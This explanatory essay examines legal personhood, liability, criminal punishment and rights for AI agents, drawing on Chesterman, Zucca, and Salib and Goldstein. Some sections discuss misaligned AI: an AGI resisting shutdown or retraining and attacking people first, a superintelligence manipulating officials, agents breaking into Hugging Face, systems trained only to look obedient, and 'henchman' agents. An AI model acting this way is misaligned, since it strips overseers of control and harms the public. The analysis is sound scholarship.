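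Chesterman identifies two grounds for making something a legal person, usefulness and moral worth. Companies are legal persons because this is useful, while the law came to recognise enslaved people and married women as full persons because denying them that status was unjust. Rivers are a mixed case. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 so that guardians could protect something valuable in itself, although nobody had to show that the river had a mind. American courts refused to do the same for two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, reasoning that an animal without duties cannot have rights. Critics pointed out that babies have rights even though they have no duties.

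Chesterman argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. Moral worth does not yet support legal personhood, because no AI system has given good evidence of consciousness. The ticket buyers, however, need a defendant with money, so their case for personhood depends on whether it would be useful. It does not require Magpie to be conscious, or to be a moral agent, which is a separate dispute.

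### From trustees to electronic persons

Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages money for another's benefit. Solum considered two main objections. The first is that a trustee who mismanages the money has to repay the loss, and a program has nothing to pay with, though it could perhaps carry insurance. The second is that a trustee needs judgement, because circumstances change in ways that whoever wrote the trust did not expect. The objection about judgement has lost much of its force since 1992, because AI agents now regularly deal with unexpected circumstances, but the objection about money has not.

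In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. An EU advisory body, the European Economic and Social Committee, objected that makers would have less reason to prevent harm if their robots bore the liability. The Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Chesterman calls both the 2017 resolution and Saudi Arabia's grant of "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia publicity stunts, which is a little unfair to the Parliament because it was trying to get victims compensated.

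Joel Leibo and colleagues have since revived the idea in a narrower form in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They propose giving each kind of AI agent whatever rights and duties would be useful, without trying to settle what the agent really is. Their model for an agent like Magpie comes from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so courts let people sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear to defend it, the court can sell it and pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues would let courts seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software in the same way. The agent would need a fixed identity, perhaps an entry in a register, so people could find it.

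Magpie is about the best case for this proposal, since it has money and no owner. The buyers would recover 75 cents for every euro they lost. But a ship is worth a lot and can only be in one harbour at a time, whereas Magpie could move its money in seconds and keep running as a copy in another country. It is also unclear how much personhood would add, because a court could treat Magpie as abandoned property, order the bank to hand over the €90,000 and tell the server company to switch Magpie off. Personhood would have the modest benefits of letting the buyers sue without first proving that no owner exists, and of keeping Magpie's earnings available to its victims if a distant cousin claimed them.

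Leibo and colleagues also discuss agents to which people might owe duties. A family that spent decades consulting an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries might come to feel a duty to look after it, much as Māori communities do towards the Whanganui River. The law could protect such a system without making it liable for anything.

### A person with no money

If Magpie's account were empty, the buyers could win in court and still get nothing. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) and warned that people would use artificial persons to escape their own liabilities. Chesterman applies the objection to a driverless car. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car, which owns nothing, should pay the damages.

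Companies already allow something similar, and courts sometimes make the people behind a company pay when they have used it for fraud. Chesterman would rather strengthen the existing rules, with strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security, than create another shield. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also hold that liability must ultimately rest with a human being or an existing legal person such as a company, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), but they do not regard AI as a mere tool. Their proposed rules range from ordinary fault-based liability through strict liability to a ban, depending on how transparent, predictable and closely supervised a system is.

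The natural reply, to make every AI person hold some money, is harder to carry out than it sounds. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reports an analysis of the problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. The following example, with invented figures, shows the difficulty.

A hypothetical delivery firm has 1,000 robots, each with a 1% chance per year of an accident that does €1 million of harm, so the firm expects ten accidents a year. If the firm owns the robots and has €100 million, it can pay every victim in full. If it instead turns each robot into a legal person with €100,000 of its own, the total is still €100 million, but each victim can claim only from the robot that hit her, so she recovers a tenth of her loss. The firm's expected bill falls from €10 million a year to €1 million. Zucca expects owners to split their activities in this way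 because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, and a capital requirement for each entity would then be ineffective.

Lawmakers could respond by adding together the liabilities of all entities under common control, as Zucca recommends. Victims could then draw on the firm's whole €100 million. But the robots run on the same AI model, so a single defect could affect all of them. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that a faulty update makes all thousand robots crash on the same day, causing €1 billion of harm. Pooling money works well when accidents happen independently, but in this case it would cover only a tenth of the harm.

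A rule borrowed from insurance would not help much. Insurance regulators require companies to be able to pay their losses in 99.5% of years. The faulty update would come in only 0.2% of years, so the firm could meet that standard with about €20 million, enough to cover twice its usual number of accidents. If the update did come, €980 million of harm would go uncompensated.

The developer of the model is best placed to prevent this. Suppose €500,000 of extra testing a year would remove the risk. The unpaid harm averages €1.96 million a year (€980 million divided by 500), so the testing is well worth doing. Whether the developer would do it depends on how much of the unpaid harm it has to bear.

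| Developer's share of the unpaid harm | Expected cost to the developer per year | Is the testing worth €500,000 to it? |
|---|---:|---|
| None | €0 | No |
| 5% | €98,000 | No |
| All | €1.96 million | Yes |

The 5% comes from finance, where a lender that bundles loans and sells them to investors (securitisation) must keep at least 5% of the risk so that it has some reason to lend carefully. Zucca compares the AI developer to the lender and the victims to the investors, except that the victims never agreed to take the risk and nobody pays them for it. He concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the harm that deployers cannot pay for, or the full harm from its model's defects if nobody can observe its safety work. In this example, a share of about 26% would be enough to pay for the testing, but more expensive precautions would need a larger share.

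Zucca does not rule out personhood for robots. But if owners and developers had to pay whatever their robots could not, personhood would save them very little, and companies would have much less reason to ask for it.

### Convicting a machine

Courts can convict companies of crimes, so some lawyers have asked whether they could convict AI systems too. In 2010, Gabriel Hallevy described three ways to assign guilt for a crime involving an AI. A person who deliberately uses an AI to steal is guilty of theft, just as if they had sent a small child to do it. A programmer or user who did not intend the crime may still be guilty if they should have foreseen it as a natural and probable result of their conduct. And the AI could be guilty if it acted with the knowledge or intent that the crime requires. Hallevy also adapted punishments for AI, replacing the death penalty with deletion and prison with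 a period out of service.

If intent means only aiming at a result, the agents that attacked Hugging Face plausibly had it. The punishments are harder to take seriously, since a year out of service might not matter to a program, and its other copies could keep working.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider whether to convict an AI when it does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no person is guilty. They think a conviction could publicly condemn the wrong and give owners a reason to take care, and that the law could attribute a guilty mind to an AI roughly as it does to a company. But they conclude that lawmakers could get most of these benefits more easily in other ways, for example by creating new offences for people who develop or use AI carelessly, or by making companies name a responsible person in advance. That seems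 right, as long as the named person has the power to stop the system and isn't there mainly to take the blame.

Some US states have ruled out AI personhood by statute, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Utah's statute also denies legal personhood to plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things. In 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced House Bill 469, which would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property or running companies, and leave people responsible for harm the systems cause.

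Legislators who worry about AI shields should look at company law as well as personhood, because a ban on personhood alone may not achieve much. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows someone to set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it will do whatever an AI system decides, and then withdraw. Other lawyers doubt that a company with no members could survive, though two companies might get around this by owning each other. If any version of this works, Magpie could control a legal person without being one. The ticket buyers would then have somebody to sue, but a less scrupulous founder could use the same arrangement to set up a thousand companies with only €100 each.

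### When nobody can enforce a judgment

Even a simple court order against Magpie depends on a bank to freeze the account and a server company to shut the system down. Chesterman notes that licences, liability and punishment all assume that the state can compel obedience. A superintelligence might predict and block attempts to restrain it, or manipulate the officials in charge. A court might order Cedar, the imagined system that shut down a country's power grid, to pay €10 billion. A parliament can create a legal duty to pay by passing a statute, but the state may no longer have the power to make Cedar comply.

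Chesterman doubts that making a superintelligence a legal person would help, since its creators could escape blame and the system itself might have no assets or conscience and might never die. He sets out four alternatives, each of which depends on assumptions about the system's goals and power.

| Option | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve legal personhood for human beings and their institutions | Whatever the system wants, it can act only through people and companies that courts can control | The system controls the people and companies, and its lack of legal status makes no difference |
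| Make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines | The system may have dangerous aims, but nobody has built it yet and states can find those who try | Someone builds it in secret, and the state can punish the builders but not stop the system |
| Let AI act on behalf of people but never in its own name | The system pursues the task it was given, and its owner can still correct it | The system pursues its own aims, and the owner is liable for conduct that nobody could prevent |
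| Agree an international charter and adapt it as AI changes | The system leaves governments free to act, and they can agree faster than it gains power | The rules come too late, or the system moves to a country that has not signed |

A country could adopt several of these options at once. Reserving personhood for people would take little effort and would stop judges from gradually extending it to AI, but it would not make a powerful system safer. The criminal ban is the only option that does not depend on controlling a superintelligence after someone has built it. Chesterman favours keeping AI as property for now, with people responsible for it, and reconsidering if a system ever shows lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability.

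### Whether rights could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that giving AGI rights could protect people from it. They expect AGI to have some goals that its developers did not want, because nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. The company that owns such a system will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system will want to stop the company. Threatening to punish the AGI would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted. Each side therefore has a reason to attack before the other does.

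Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AI. The numbers are only illustrative, and higher is better.

| What the two sides do | Result without AI rights | Result with AI contract rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, from trade |

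If the AI has no rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and each get 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to delete the AI would be too weak to solve the problem, because whatever it gives the AI comes at people's expense, and the AI would expect them to break it. Whether the promise could keep the peace also depends heavily on the exact numbers. People would have to leave the AI with more than 1,000 and still have more than 3,000 for themselves, which is possible when there is 5,000 to divide but not if conflict reduces the total to 3,999.

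Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AGI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In the model, each deal earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 deals each has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. The AGI would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it. Companies, which are also non-human and have their own goals, already have all these rights.

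Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence. In one randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI, because neither side in that conflict could copy itself a million times or expect to be far more intelligent than the other within a few years.

The sums are also less favourable to trade than they look. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But suppose each deal has a 0.1% chance of being the last, perhaps because people might repeal the AI's rights. The expected value of trading is then only 3,000 (3 divided by 0.001), however patient the two sides are, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trading is better only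 if the chance of a breakdown stays below 0.06% per deal, though larger gains from each deal would raise that limit.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to believe that the other will choose trade. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. The AGI then does better by trading only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. This problem is one reason Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still force AI to work for them. Giving something up at that stage would be good evidence that people meant to keep their word.

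The argument assumes that trade can serve the AGI's aims, which is a strong assumption. An AGI that wanted to find prime numbers might do well by trading with people, but one whose main goal was that nobody could ever switch it off might not, because every person left in power would be a threat to it.

It also assumes that an AI system is strong enough to threaten people but would still lose something by fighting them. Such a system could be better than people at everything and still have a reason to trade with them. The AGI that looks for primes might repair servers faster than any engineer, but steering repair robots would take computing time away from its search. It could give an engineer a vaccine formula in exchange for the repairs and be better off. This reasoning fails if the AGI is short of something that people need to live. If it is short of energy, Salib and Goldstein expect it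 to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". And if it could defeat people with almost no losses and had no use for their work, giving it rights would make no difference.

Rights might even help an AGI reach that point, since it could spend its earnings on making itself stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve themselves without human oversight or buy weapons and political influence, and they would have no general right to privacy or to make copies of themselves. An AGI with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules, which partly answers the objection that an artificial person has no money. But the rules would be weakest when they mattered most, because a fine that nobody could collect afterwards would not deter an AGI that needed only one forbidden upgrade to become unstoppable.

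*Against Coercion* goes further and would give an AI permanent ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and of the computers it needs. It suggests that a superintelligence would keep the bargain partly because the same rules would protect it from other superintelligences. This assumes that there are several of roughly equal strength, because a single dominant system would not need that protection.

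Critics worry that rights like these would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts balance conflicting rights all the time. The police can arrest a violent man despite his right to liberty, provided he gets a hearing. An AI could do serious harm before any hearing, so the operator would have to switch it off first. Acting before a hearing may be easier to justify for an AI than for a person, because the operator could save the system and restart it if the court ruled the shutdown a mistake.

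### Duties without personhood

Lawmakers could also give AI duties without giving it any rights. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not be legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. Under Spanish tax law, for instance, an inheritance can be a taxpayer before anyone has accepted it.

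O'Keefe and colleagues would require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the person they serve. If a minister told an agent to search a journalist's tax records for something embarrassing, a law-following agent would refuse, while a henchman would do it if nobody was likely to notice. The difference matters most in government, where immunity rules often prevent people from suing afterwards, so they suggest that a government agency might have to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it.

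Earlier proposals of this kind usually involved translating laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead rely on the ability of AI systems to now read laws as written and reason about how they apply. They care most that AI systems obey central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules against injuring people, and they do not expect perfect obedience to every regulation.

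The proposal could also close the loophole that let the plant nursery escape vicarious liability for its AI agent's mistake. If the agent had a legal duty to take care, it could breach that duty, and a court could make the nursery pay as it would for a careless gardener, even if the agent had no money of its own.

The idea interests people who disagree about personhood. Diamantis, who warned against artificial persons in 2017, and Salib, who would give AI property rights, both contributed to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

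The main attraction of making a superintelligence truly want to obey the law is that it would do so even if no state could punish it. Salib and Goldstein assume that an AGI's goals will be partly wrong and hope that its power will be limited. O'Keefe and colleagues can allow for much greater power, but only if developers give the system the right motivation. If training only taught the system to look obedient in tests, it would still be willing to break the law for its own ends. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that telling an AI the rules is not enough to make it follow them.

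A superintelligence could also do great damage without breaking the law. Most laws are written for people with limited money, time and intelligence. Nobody needs a law against one buyer acquiring most of the world's farmland in a month if no buyer could do it. A superintelligence might do it while obeying every existing law, and might also draft new laws for busy legislators who could not follow all of their consequences. Lawmakers would need to limit how much property and political influence any AI could acquire, and to do so while they could still write the rules without the AI's help.
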